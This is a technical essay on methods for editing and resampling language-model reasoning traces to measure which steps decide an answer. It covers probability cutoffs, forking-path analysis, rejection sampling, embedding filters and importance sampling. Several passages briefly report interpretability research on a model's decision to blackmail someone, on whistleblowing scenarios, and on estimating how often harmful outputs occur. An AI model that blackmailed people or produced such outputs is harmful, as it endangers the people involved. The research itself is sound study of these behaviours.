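Suppose an edit passes only if each of its tokens has a probability of at least 5%. Since probabilities sum to one, at most 20 tokens can qualify at any position. If the top token has a probability of 97%, no other token can qualify, because the rest total only 3%. An edit that changes the result of 111 + 400 would therefore fail, since a competent model is almost certain to write 511.

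The same rule can be very lenient over a whole sentence. Twelve tokens at exactly 5% each all pass, but their joint probability is 0.05¹², or about 2 in 10¹⁶, so the model would practically never write that sentence.

The rule can also reject the model's ordinary writing. Suppose that at every position, the tokens with probability below 5% have a combined probability of 4%. Sampling from the unmodified distribution then produces one of them about once every 25 tokens. About 56% of the model's own 20-token sentences would contain at least one and be rejected.

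A cutoff on the probability of the whole sentence penalises length more directly, because each additional token multiplies the total by at most one. A cutoff of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a total surprisal of 6.9. If the mean surprisal is 0.5 per token, a 13-token sentence passes and a 14-token sentence fails, although both are equally natural. The cutoff therefore favours "They are two customers" over a fuller explanation of why the discount does not apply. Dividing by length removes the penalty but brings back the problem with sentence A.

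The penalty also affects comparisons between whole lines of reasoning. *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, by Richardson, Feng and colleagues, treats a trace as a small computer program with random choices. Each step becomes a true-or-false variable with its own probability, the dependencies between steps become if-then conditions, and the program returns the answer. One example asks whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests. The steps are that they were musicians (0.86), that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests (0.96) and that the answer is therefore no (0.53). The program returns "no" only if all three hold, which has a probability of 0.44, the product of the three probabilities. If each step's probability is the one the language model assigns to it, this product is the probability of the trace.

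In another example, a model considers whether a sea kayak fits into a normal car. The argument for "no" has three steps with scores of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, already adjusted for the length of each step. The argument for "yes" has two, with 0.921 and 0.92. The steps for "no" are slightly better on average, but multiplying them gives 0.79, compared with 0.85 for "yes". Richardson and colleagues show when this happens. If chain 1 has the better mean log-likelihood, it also has the higher total only if

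$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} < \frac{|\bar\ell_2|}{|\bar\ell_1|}$$

where n is the number of steps in a chain and ℓ̄ its mean log-likelihood. In the kayak example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side about 1.05, so the shorter argument wins.

Writing a trace as a program makes a scoring rule's assumptions easy to inspect and lets us calculate exactly how much the answer's probability depends on each step. But the program doesn't show what the model would have written if a step had been different. In the example about The Police, the program raises an error if a step is false, whereas a language model would write something else and continue. Someone would have to add those alternative continuations to the program, and finding them is the hard part of editing a trace.

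### The sampler's own cutoff

Top-p sampling already imposes a cutoff. With p at 0.95, the discarded tokens have a combined probability of at most 5%, so any token above 5% is kept. Top-p is therefore never stricter than a 5% token cutoff applied to the same probabilities, and it is often much looser. If forty tokens have a probability of 2.5% each, top-p keeps 38 of them, while the 5% cutoff removes all forty and leaves no allowed next token.

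Temperature can reverse this comparison. Macar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%. That temperature lowers the second token's probability to about 1.5%, and top-p then removes it. The second token meets a 5% cutoff on the model's original probabilities, but this sampler would never draw it. So a cutoff means little unless the experimenter says which probabilities it applies to.

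### Ranking an edit among the model's own sentences

Any fixed number will be too strict at some positions and too lenient at others. An alternative is to ask how surprising the model's own sentences are at the same point. The experimenter samples N sentences from the same prefix, scores them all, and finds the candidate's place among them:

$$u(T)=\frac{1+\#\{k: I(S^{(k)})\ge I(T)\}}{N+1}$$

Here S⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th sampled sentence. If 9 of 199 samples are at least as surprising as the candidate, u is 10/200, or 5%. A sentence drawn from the model at that point is equally likely to have any rank among the samples, so a rule that rejects candidates with u of 5% or less rejects no more than about 5% of the model's own sentences. This holds whether the model's distribution at that point is concentrated on a few sentences or spread over many. The test also takes little compute, because each sample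 only needs to be one sentence long. At 20 tokens per sentence, 199 samples take about 4,000 tokens.

Ranking by total surprisal penalizes a long candidate only if the model seldom writes such long sentences at that point. But a candidate with one very unlikely token can still rank well. Sentence A, with a total of 9.36, might rank in the middle of the samples despite having such a token. Ranking the lowest token probability in the same way, alongside the total, addresses this.

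The number of samples also limits the resolution of u. With 199 samples, u cannot fall below 0.5%, so a sentence the model writes once in a thousand attempts may get the same score as one it writes once in a billion. The ranking identifies edits that clearly look unusual, but it cannot prove that the model would ever have expressed the idea in an edit.

### Forking Paths Analysis

The best-documented use of a token cutoff is Forking Paths Analysis, a method for finding single tokens that decide an answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and explains the need for a cutoff with a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". Making the next word "coconut" would change almost any story, but it would teach us nothing about the stories the model writes. The interesting choices are between words the model might really use, such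 as "hotel" and "spaceship".

The group tested GPT-3.5, a model from before the era of reasoning models, which wrote short chains of thought when prompted to do so. For each question, they first generated a base path, the trace that results from always taking the most probable token. At every position t, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They put each of these in place of the original token, discarded the rest of the trace and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. This gives an outcome distribution for each token w, written o with the subscripts t and w, and the distribution for the position is their weighted average:

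$$o_t=\sum_{w}P(w\mid q,x^*_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

The weights keep unlikely tokens in proportion. If a 6% alternative completely changes the answer, it moves the average by no more than about six percentage points. (The paper also weights each sampled continuation by its own probability, but a plain count of the samples is enough, since likelier continuations already occur more often.)

One question required identifying an American actress born on a certain day in 1972. GPT-3.5's leading answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, it was almost certain to answer Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. If the token was "Robin" instead, the outcome was completely different. In a physics question, the model gave a 54% probability to an acceleration starting with 9 and 29% to one starting with 8. It wrote 9.8, although the correct option was 8.9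 and the equation it had just written also gave 8.9. In one arithmetic problem, even the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" changed the leading wrong answer from $3,528 to $504.

Bigelow and colleagues looked for forks in two ways. The first was change point detection, a statistical method that finds abrupt and lasting shifts in the outcome distribution along the base path. The second was survival analysis, which asks how likely the base path is to get through to the end without a sampled alternative that would greatly change the outcome. The hazard h at position t is the total probability of all such alternatives, and survival is the chance of avoiding every one so far:

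$$h(t)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid q,x^*_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[d(o_{t,w},o_{t,w^*})>0.6\right],\qquad \text{Surv}(t)=\prod_{t'=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(t')\bigr)$$

Here, w* is the token on the base path, and d is the Euclidean distance between two outcome distributions. With only two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 means that about 42 percentage points of probability move from one answer to the other. The definition of survival used here is the standard one. The formula printed in the paper instead subtracts the product of the hazards from one, which would make survival rise along the trace, but the paper's curves fall.

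| Task | Traces with at least one change point | Mean survival to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a flipped coin | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% | 0.27 |

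The two measures were unrelated across traces, and the coin task shows how they can differ. The model was confident of its answer throughout, so there were no change points, yet survival was only 0.20. Small risks accumulate over a trace, so a hazard of 1% at each of 200 positions leaves a survival of 0.13.

Even when survival is low, most ordinary responses could still end the same way. The calculation returns to the base path after every harmless alternative, but a real response soon leaves that path and then has its own risks.

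The probability of the base token was only weakly related to the probability of a change point, and the slight correlation was positive, so forks were not simply accidents caused by unlikely tokens. A cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens therefore still leaves many consequential choices to study. The researchers never sampled tokens below 5%, so their results don't show how many more such choices lie there.

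The cutoff is also easier to meet here than it would be for a handwritten sentence, because the edit is only one token long and the model writes everything after it. In a fixed twelve-token sentence, each token would have to pass the same 5% test, and even if all twelve passed, the model might still not put those words together.

The main drawback was the cost of about a million tokens per trace, or roughly $2 at the time, which limited the study to 30 questions per task. Using 10 to 20 continuations would have found nearly as many change points as using 30. But the cost rises with roughly the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more positions to test and longer continuations from each. A trace twenty times as long would cost about 400 times as much, which makes the original method impractical for most modern reasoning traces.

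### Later work on single tokens

With 30 continuations, a share near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so some apparent forks could be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this with two models of 8 billion parameters, Llama-3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on 100 multiple-choice questions. They kept the 5% cutoff but sampled 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Most of the small fluctuations disappeared at the rate expected of sampling noise, which halves when the sample is four times as large, but the sharp changes at forks remained.

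Neighbouring positions between forks have nearly the same outcome distribution, so they can share data, and estimates need fewer samples. Sampling at every fourth token and pooling the data this way made estimates from 30 continuations about as accurate as estimates from 100. Near the largest forks, though, pooling was slightly worse than using the raw counts, and sampling only every sixteenth token effectively missed the forks. For the reasoning model, alternatives were tested at the start of each sentence instead of at every token.

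A single ordinary word can change the meaning of a sentence. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a problem about a book that sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, which asks for the profit or loss if the book sells for 25.75 instead. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters correctly calculated the cost price as 25.00 and then wrote that it would "calculate the loss". The correct answer, a 3% profit, was still a real possibility until the model wrote the word "loss", after which it settled on a 3% loss.

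Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards the correct answer by changing its internal activations. This worked fairly well up to that word and almost never afterwards. Across the positions in this example, success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach the correct answer unaided. A simple linear readout of the model's internal state predicted the outcome distribution better than a readout from a different model that had processed the same text. If such readouts work more widely, experimenters could use them to find the positions with real alternatives without sampling at every one. So far, steering has been tested on four questions and prediction on ten, all with one small model.

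In competition mathematics, the decisive tokens may look trivial. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches from a greedy trace at chosen points, and the most common tokens at those points were variables, digits and symbols such as "=" and "−". On one set of problems, 83% of the points fell in the middle of, or immediately after, a key reasoning step. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* tests each alternative with several rollouts before it counts a position as a fork, which excludes positions where the candidates are synonyms.

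### Filters on whole sentences

Few studies accept or reject inserted reasoning by a stated probability or perplexity, so there is little direct evidence on how many edits pass a given cutoff or how the measured effects change as the cutoff becomes stricter. Forking Paths Analysis uses a clear cutoff, but applies it to single tokens and does not test other values.

In an appendix, Macar and colleagues report the closest experiment on sentences. In their main experiments, inserted sentences changed a model's decision to blackmail someone far more when they were resampled from the model at that point than when they came from elsewhere. They then had an AI agent write the insertions with access to the model's log-probabilities, so that it could choose wording to which the model assigned high probability. These sentences still had less effect than the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest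 that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of individual tokens.

That explanation is plausible but hard to test with this experiment, which had no fixed cutoff. The paper also does not report how probable the agent's sentences were compared with the sampled ones. As with handwritten insertions, the agent's doubts may have been more generic than the model's own, so they could have had less influence even if they were just as probable. Repeating the experiment with matched surprisal and matched content would separate these possibilities.

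*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) tested the advice to choose the trace with the lowest perplexity when a training example has several. This worked poorly for teaching a small model to judge whether one event caused another. Traces with fuller explanations worked better, even though they did not have the lowest perplexity. A plausible edit is not the same as good training material, but selecting either for predictability can remove useful content.

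### Probable sentences can be poor edits

The most probable text is often atypical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about a hundred billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads. Yet all heads will almost certainly never come up, because it is only one sequence and a vast number of sequences have about 70 heads. Similarly, in language, Holtzman and colleagues found that text chosen to maximise probability tends to be bland and repetitive.

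An editor who searches for the lowest surprisal will run into the same problem. In the pens trace, "Pens cost 3 euros each" probably has very low surprisal almost anywhere because it repeats the question, but it changes nothing. Ranking a candidate among the model's own sentences can catch such an edit if the experimenter also treats a sentence as unusual when it is far less surprising than the samples.

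A sentence can be highly probable under the model and still be false or unreasonable. In the question about the actress, GPT-3.5's most probable choice was "Mia", which was wrong. An experiment on how the model behaves can still use "Mia", because the model does make this mistake. Experimenters therefore need the model's probabilities, not a reader's sense of what is reasonable, to measure plausibility. They also need to check separately that the edit expresses what they intended.

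### Rare steps can matter most

A strict cutoff also excludes steps that are important precisely because the model seldom takes them. There is a simple mathematical reason for this. The chance of an answer before a step must be at least the chance of taking the step multiplied by the chance of the answer after it:

$$P(\text{step}) \le \frac{P(\text{answer before the step})}{P(\text{answer after the step})}$$

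The more a step raises a model's chance of solving a problem, the less often the model can write that step on its own. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time from a given prefix, and 80% of the time once it has written a certain idea. It can then write that idea next in at most one attempt in 16. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time from the prefix, the limit is one in 80.

Such steps are common on hard problems. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured the chance of a correct answer at successive points in a trace, using 128 rollouts per point. They give the example of a competition problem that becomes easy once the solver notices that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 equals (n² + 3n + 1)². On problems that a model solved only some of the time, 36 to 62% of its correct traces, depending on the model, contained a sudden, large increase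 in the chance of a correct answer. Many of these increases came from a recognisable insight, but others came from steps that looked trivial, such as a simple calculation that was difficult for the model.

A token cutoff can let a rare idea through. Three token choices with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 10% have a joint probability of 0.9%, yet each passes a 5% cutoff. The same idea would fail if it depended on a single token with a probability of 0.9%. Whether an idea counts as plausible can therefore depend on how the model happens to phrase it, which is a poor basis for deciding what to study.

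A strict plausibility cutoff can also prevent edits from changing the model's behaviour. *Thought Editing* compared ways to steer reasoning models and found that regenerating an unwanted passage failed in all five settings. Once a model was heading towards a behaviour, the new text usually expressed the same behaviour in other words. The method filtered by phrase rather than likelihood, but a strict likelihood cutoff would have the same problem, because the alternatives closest to what the model would write are often paraphrases.

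The right cutoff therefore depends on the question. To learn what a rare idea would do if the model had it, an experimenter can accept a very improbable step, as long as the model sometimes writes it. To learn how much the idea contributes to the model's usual behaviour, the experimenter also has to account for its probability, as Forking Paths Analysis does. If a step occurs in 1% of attempts and shifts the probability of an answer by 80 percentage points, it changes the overall probability of that answer by only 0.8 points. Reporting both the effect size and the edit's probability answers both questions and lets readers apply a stricter cutoff.

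## Sampling replacement sentences from the model itself

Instead of writing a replacement and then checking how probable it is, an experimenter can have the model write it. To test sentence 2 of the pens trace, the experimenter would:

1. cut the trace just before sentence 2, keeping the question and sentence 1;
2. have the model write the next sentence many times from that point;
3. keep the sentences with the wanted meaning, such as a denial of the discount, or, if any change will do, those that differ in meaning from the original;
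4. let the model continue from each kept sentence to a final answer;
5. let it continue from the original sentence 2 as well, and compare the two outcome distributions.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of rejection sampling, which samples from one part of a distribution by sampling from the whole and discarding anything outside that part.

Filtering the sampled sentences before continuing them uses far fewer tokens than filtering afterwards. Suppose that 2% of the sampled sentences deny the discount, that a sentence takes 20 tokens and a continuation 4,000, and that the experimenter wants 100 denials. Sampling the roughly 5,000 sentences needed uses 100,000 tokens, and continuing the 100 accepted ones uses another 400,000. Continuing all 5,000 before filtering would use about 20 million.

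If the replacement can have any meaning that differs from the original's, many more samples pass. There is then also a reason to finish every rollout before checking its replacement sentence, because the same rollouts can be used to study two sentences. Rollouts that start just after sentence 5 show what happens when sentence 5 is kept and what happens when the model rewrites sentence 6. Bogdan and colleagues use them for both purposes.

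### Why this changes the model least

Let p(T) be the probability that the model writes sentence T after the prefix, C the set of sentences with the wanted property, and P(C) their total probability. Any method that always inserts a sentence from C amounts to some distribution q over C. Its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{T\in C} q(T)\ln\frac{q(T)}{p(T)}$$

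Within C, the model's own distribution conditioned on C is p(T | C) = p(T)/P(C). Replacing p(T) with P(C) · p(T | C) splits the divergence in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid C)\bigr)-\ln P(C)$$

The last term is the same for every q, and the other term is zero if q equals the conditioned distribution and positive otherwise. So among distributions whose samples always have the property, the model conditioned on C is the closest to the original model, with divergence −ln P(C). Rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses the same result to define the ideal way of imposing a requirement on a model's output. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) explains that the divergence has to be measured in this direction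 because the reverse is infinite whenever the new distribution excludes something the model can write.

If 2% of samples express doubt, the divergence is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and getting one accepted sentence takes 50 draws on average. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence. Every additional 2.3 nats multiplies that number by ten. But 50 draws have a 36% chance of containing no expression of doubt, and it takes 149 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one.

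By the same formula, inserting the same sentence every time gives a divergence equal to that sentence's surprisal. If the exact words have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the divergence is 11.5 nats, compared with 3.9 for sampling an expression of doubt from the model. The rest of the rollout adds nothing to the divergence in either case, because the model writes it as usual.

However, the closest distribution doesn't isolate the property. When the model denies the discount, it may also tend to sound more hesitant or reread the question, so the experiment measures the effect of the denial together with any such habits. An experimenter who wants denials without hesitation has to define C more narrowly, which leaves fewer samples.

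One shortcut is to block every token that would make the wanted property impossible as the model writes the sentence. Lipkin and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using a rule that no word may have more than five letters. The model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no good way to continue.

The shortcut of blocking tokens can distort an edit even if the sentence never gets stuck. Suppose the model starts sentence 2 with "They" 90% of the time and "But" 10% of the time, and goes on to deny the discount in 1% of the sentences starting with "They" and half of those starting with "But". About 85% of its natural denials then start with "But". Blocking tokens leaves both openings available, so 90% of the forced denials would start with "They", an opening that rarely leads to a denial.

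### When the wanted meaning is rare

At 20 tokens per sentence, the search becomes expensive as P(C) approaches zero:

| P(C) | Divergence in nats | Draws per accepted sentence | Tokens per accepted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 10 | 200 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.001% | 11.5 | 100,000 | 2 million |

When continuations are 4,000 tokens long, finding a sentence takes more compute than continuing it once P(C) falls below about 0.5%. Plain rejection sampling is practical for meanings more common than that.

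Errors in the filter can become a problem before the compute needed for sampling does. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of real denials and 0.5% of everything else. If 2% of samples are denials, 79% of the accepted sentences are real denials. If only 0.1% are, that share drops to 15%, and the experiment mostly measures the effect of the filter's mistakes.

If 300 draws contain no denial, P(C) is probably below 1%. The sampler's settings can also make P(C) exactly zero, and often do when C requires a wrong result for 111 + 400. In that case, there is no conditioned distribution to draw from.

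### Three measures of a sentence's importance

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to find out which sentences of a trace matter most. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and chose ten hard problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, for a total of 20 traces averaging about 4,200 tokens. They then generated 100 rollouts from each sentence position and left out positions where more than 98% of rollouts already agreed on the answer.

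They compared three measures:

| Measure | How the model reaches an answer | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer importance | It has to answer at once | Answers just before and just after the sentence |
| Resampling importance | It continues freely | Rollouts with the original sentence and all rollouts that replace it |
| Counterfactual importance | It continues freely | Rollouts with the original sentence and only those whose replacement means something different |

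The third measure exists because many replacements only reword the original. Write Aᵢ for the final answer when the original sentence Sᵢ stays, A′ᵢ for the answer when the model writes a replacement Tᵢ, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ for a difference in meaning. Counterfactual importance is then

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'_i\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\bigr]$$

Resampling importance is the same formula without the condition.

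Which sentences mattered most depended on the measure. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers. Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including those where the model backtracks, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that plans and changes of direction organise a trace, and that many calculations follow from them. The pattern was similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same problems.

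In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The model's chance of reaching the right answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

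The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place made a later sentence that began this count 39 percentage points more likely. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made each of five later checks 25 to 32 points more likely.

Two measurements inside the model give some independent support. Certain attention heads, the units that carry out attention, concentrated on sentences that planned, expressed uncertainty or checked work. Sentences that received more attention from these heads also tended to have larger effects on later sentences, with a modest rank correlation of 0.22. The effects of blocking all attention to a sentence correlated with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 traces, with a similarly modest average correlation of 0.20.

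Forcing an answer is still a useful way to see when a model has settled on one, and it takes little compute. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, read the model's answer probabilities after each step instead of sampling. They found that models often commit to an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Their method locates where an answer becomes stable, but it doesn't reveal what the model would have written without an earlier step.

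### What the filter on meaning lets through

Counterfactual importance depends on a program that decides whether two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues convert each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers, so that related sentences have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. They count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and resampled sentences in their data.

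A cutoff at the median keeps enough rollouts for a comparison, but it labels half of all replacements as different regardless of meaning. Half of the paraphrases would count as changes of meaning if the model mostly paraphrased itself, and half of the real changes would count as repetitions if it mostly changed the subject.

Embeddings also have trouble with the small changes that matter in reasoning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of sentence similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar. In a more extreme example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differ only by the words "very well" have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

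*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces the problem to shared wording. People usually reverse a sentence by adding or swapping a word, but restate it by writing a new sentence. About 72% of the words in a reversed pair appeared in both sentences, compared with only 6% in a faithfully restated pair. On a small set of eight pairs of each kind, cosine similarity scored every reversal above every restatement. The paper suggests that this difference in word overlap may also have made embeddings look worse at negation than they are. These studies used different data from *Thought Anchors*, and possibly different embedding models, so their figures don't give an error rate for it.

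In the pens trace, the filter would probably discard "They can't order together, so the discount doesn't apply" as too similar to the original. It might keep "Twelve is more than ten, which means 10% off" as different. The first mistake removes rollouts in which the answer changes, and the second adds rollouts in which the answer stays the same. Both mistakes make the original sentence look less important than it is.

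This particularly affects calculations. "Ten per cent of 36 is 3.60" and "Ten per cent of 36 is 36" share nearly all their words, but the second would make the answer wrong. If the filter treats such pairs as equivalent, it keeps mostly rewordings or different steps and few different results. Part of the gap between plans and calculations could therefore come from the filter. Checking a sample of pairs by hand for each type of sentence would show how much.

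When an experimenter searches for a particular meaning, a different problem is that a similarity test may accept a sentence with the opposite meaning. For experiments on blackmail and whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues chose sentences expressing doubt and other attitudes by their similarity to the intended meaning. "Now I'm sure" could score close to "I'm not sure". To measure counterfactual importance, they used another embedding model, trained partly on judging whether sentences contradict each other. That training may help it detect reversed meanings, but they kept the cutoff at the median. A language model could judge meaning instead, but it would need more compute and make errors of its own.

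### Noise when few rollouts survive

The filter also discards data, and it discards more for some kinds of sentences than for others. Bogdan and colleagues found that the model wrote something different more often when it replaced plans and expressions of uncertainty than when it replaced calculations. If only ten of 100 rollouts survive, the 95% margin of error on the share that reach a given answer can be as large as 31 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that counterfactual importance is unreliable with fewer than about ten surviving rollouts.

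The noise also pushes estimates of KL divergence upwards, because the divergence can't be negative. Suppose a sentence has no effect at all. With K possible answers, n surviving rollouts on one side and m rollouts on the other, the expected estimate is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With five common answers and 100 rollouts on each side, this is 0.04. If only ten rollouts remain on one side, it is 0.22, which is over 40% of the divergence in the pens example. An answer that occurs after the replacement but never with the original sentence makes the estimate infinite. The usual fix is to add a small amount to every count, but then the result depends partly on that amount.

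This bias should raise the apparent importance of calculations, because fewer of their rollouts survive. Calculations still appeared less important than plans, so the bias does not explain the main finding.

It is less clear what the filter corrects. Bogdan and colleagues write that resampling importance may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps replacing with similar ones. But if the similar replacements have the same effect as the original, including them should make the measured difference smaller. An overestimate would have to come from sampling noise or from replacements that count as similar but have different effects.

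A divergence is also hard to interpret on its own. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) translates it into probabilities using a standard bound, Pinsker's inequality. No answer's probability can differ by more than the square root of half the divergence. In the pens example, the divergence is 0.52, so the limit is 51 percentage points, fairly close to the actual shift of 45.

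### A signed measure without a filter

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a step moves the model towards an answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They also raise the problem of too few different samples. Their alternative is the step's advantage (a term from reinforcement learning), which is the chance of reaching the trace's final answer after the step minus the chance before it.

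Advantage can be calculated without judging what the replacements mean, but it measures only how much a sentence changes the chance of an answer from what it was before that sentence. Suppose the model denies the discount in 2% of replacements, and that it then answers 32.40 euros 35% of the time, compared with 80% otherwise. Before sentence 2, the chance of 32.40 euros is 79.1%. The original sentence therefore has an advantage of 0.9 percentage points, although replacing it with a denial would lower the chance by 45 points. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have no advantage because the model was going to write it anyway.

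They tested small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with 50 rollouts per step. To avoid mistaking noise for an effect, they looked for lasting jumps in the chance of the final answer and counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95% confident that it moved that chance by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of the total in the smallest model with its reasoning mode off and even less with it on.

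With reasoning on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the steps most often consequential in correct traces. Uncertainty ranks highly in both studies, but calculations rank highly only in this one. The difference could come from the missing filter, from the smaller model, for which calculations may be harder, or from the longer steps, which ran from one blank line to the next. The evidence that backtracking matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that calculations matter little.

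### Spending fewer samples

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a 144-sentence trace requires 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if the continuations average half the length of the trace. Macar and colleagues say this compute requirement is the main limitation of their approach and suggest choosing more carefully which positions to resample.

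Reading the trace is a poor way to choose those positions. Du and colleagues give two examples of a model rechecking its work on a geometry problem. In the first, the model suspects an error in the problem setup, which has no effect on the answer. In the second, it doubts the coordinates of a point, which raises the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked language models to pick out consequential steps from the text, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum score that noise in the data allowed.

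An experimenter studying a type of sentence can instead spread the samples over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job candidates. They generated 500 traces for each version of the prompt, resampled only once from each sentence, grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the effects within each cluster. Sentences that described a candidate as overqualified, for example, made the model more likely to answer "no". The averages are reliable because they pool many traces, but they don't measure the effect of a single sentence in a single trace.

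When the model rarely writes sentences with the wanted meaning, experimenters can sample from a proposal, a modified version of the model that writes them more often. They then correct for the modification with importance sampling, which gives each sentence T the weight p(T)/q(T), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

Suppose the model denies the discount in only two ways, writing "But they are two customers" 1.6% of the time and "Neither order reaches ten on its own" 0.4% of the time. With a hint in the prompt, it writes the first 10% of the time and the second 40%. Dividing each sentence's probability without the hint by its probability with the hint gives weights of 0.16 and 0.01. In 100 draws with the hint, we expect about ten of the first sentence, with a total weight of 1.6, and forty of the second, with a total weight of 0.4, which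 restores the original ratio of four to one. Because the weights are so unequal, these 50 sentences are only as informative as about 15 unweighted ones, but 100 draws without the hint would produce only about two.

The proposal must give some probability to every sentence in C that the original model can write. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ensure this by mixing in some of the original model. They change the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and can then estimate how often such answers occur with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needs. A proposal can still give too little probability to an output that is common under the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such an output receives a very large weight when it does appear,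 and that a few of these cases can dominate the estimate.

Prompting is the simplest way to make a proposal, but it can distort the result if the samples aren't weighted. Kim and colleagues wanted 30-token texts containing the word "amazing", which their model produced once in 435 attempts. Asking for the word made it far more frequent, but the texts became less varied and the word came too early. A proposal trained to imitate the natural examples produced the word 42% of the time and stayed much closer to those examples. Training it took hundreds of thousands of samples, which would make little sense for a single position in one trace.

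Sequential Monte Carlo corrects sentences as they are being written. It extends many partial sentences at once, weights each by how well it fits the requirement so far, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. Lipkin and colleagues use it to correct the distortion caused by blocking tokens. In the example with two openings, the forced denials that start with "They" would have a weight of 0.01 and those that start with "But" a weight of 0.5, which brings the share of "But" back to 85%. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) adds a score that favors partial sentences containing words typical of the wanted construction. A better score makes the estimates less noisy, but even a poor score leaves the target distribution unchanged.

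*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal. It samples every token from the original model but gives promising beginnings more continuations. At intervals, it uses the model's internal states to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then gives each group about the same number of texts and adjusts their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

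For example, suppose 4 of 100 unfinished texts look promising, and each text has a weight of 0.01. The method expands these 4 to 50 and reduces the other 96 to 50. Each promising text then has a weight of 0.0008, and each of the others has a weight of 0.0192. If ten of the promising texts and none of the others end in the rare event, its estimated probability is 0.8%. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is still correct on average.

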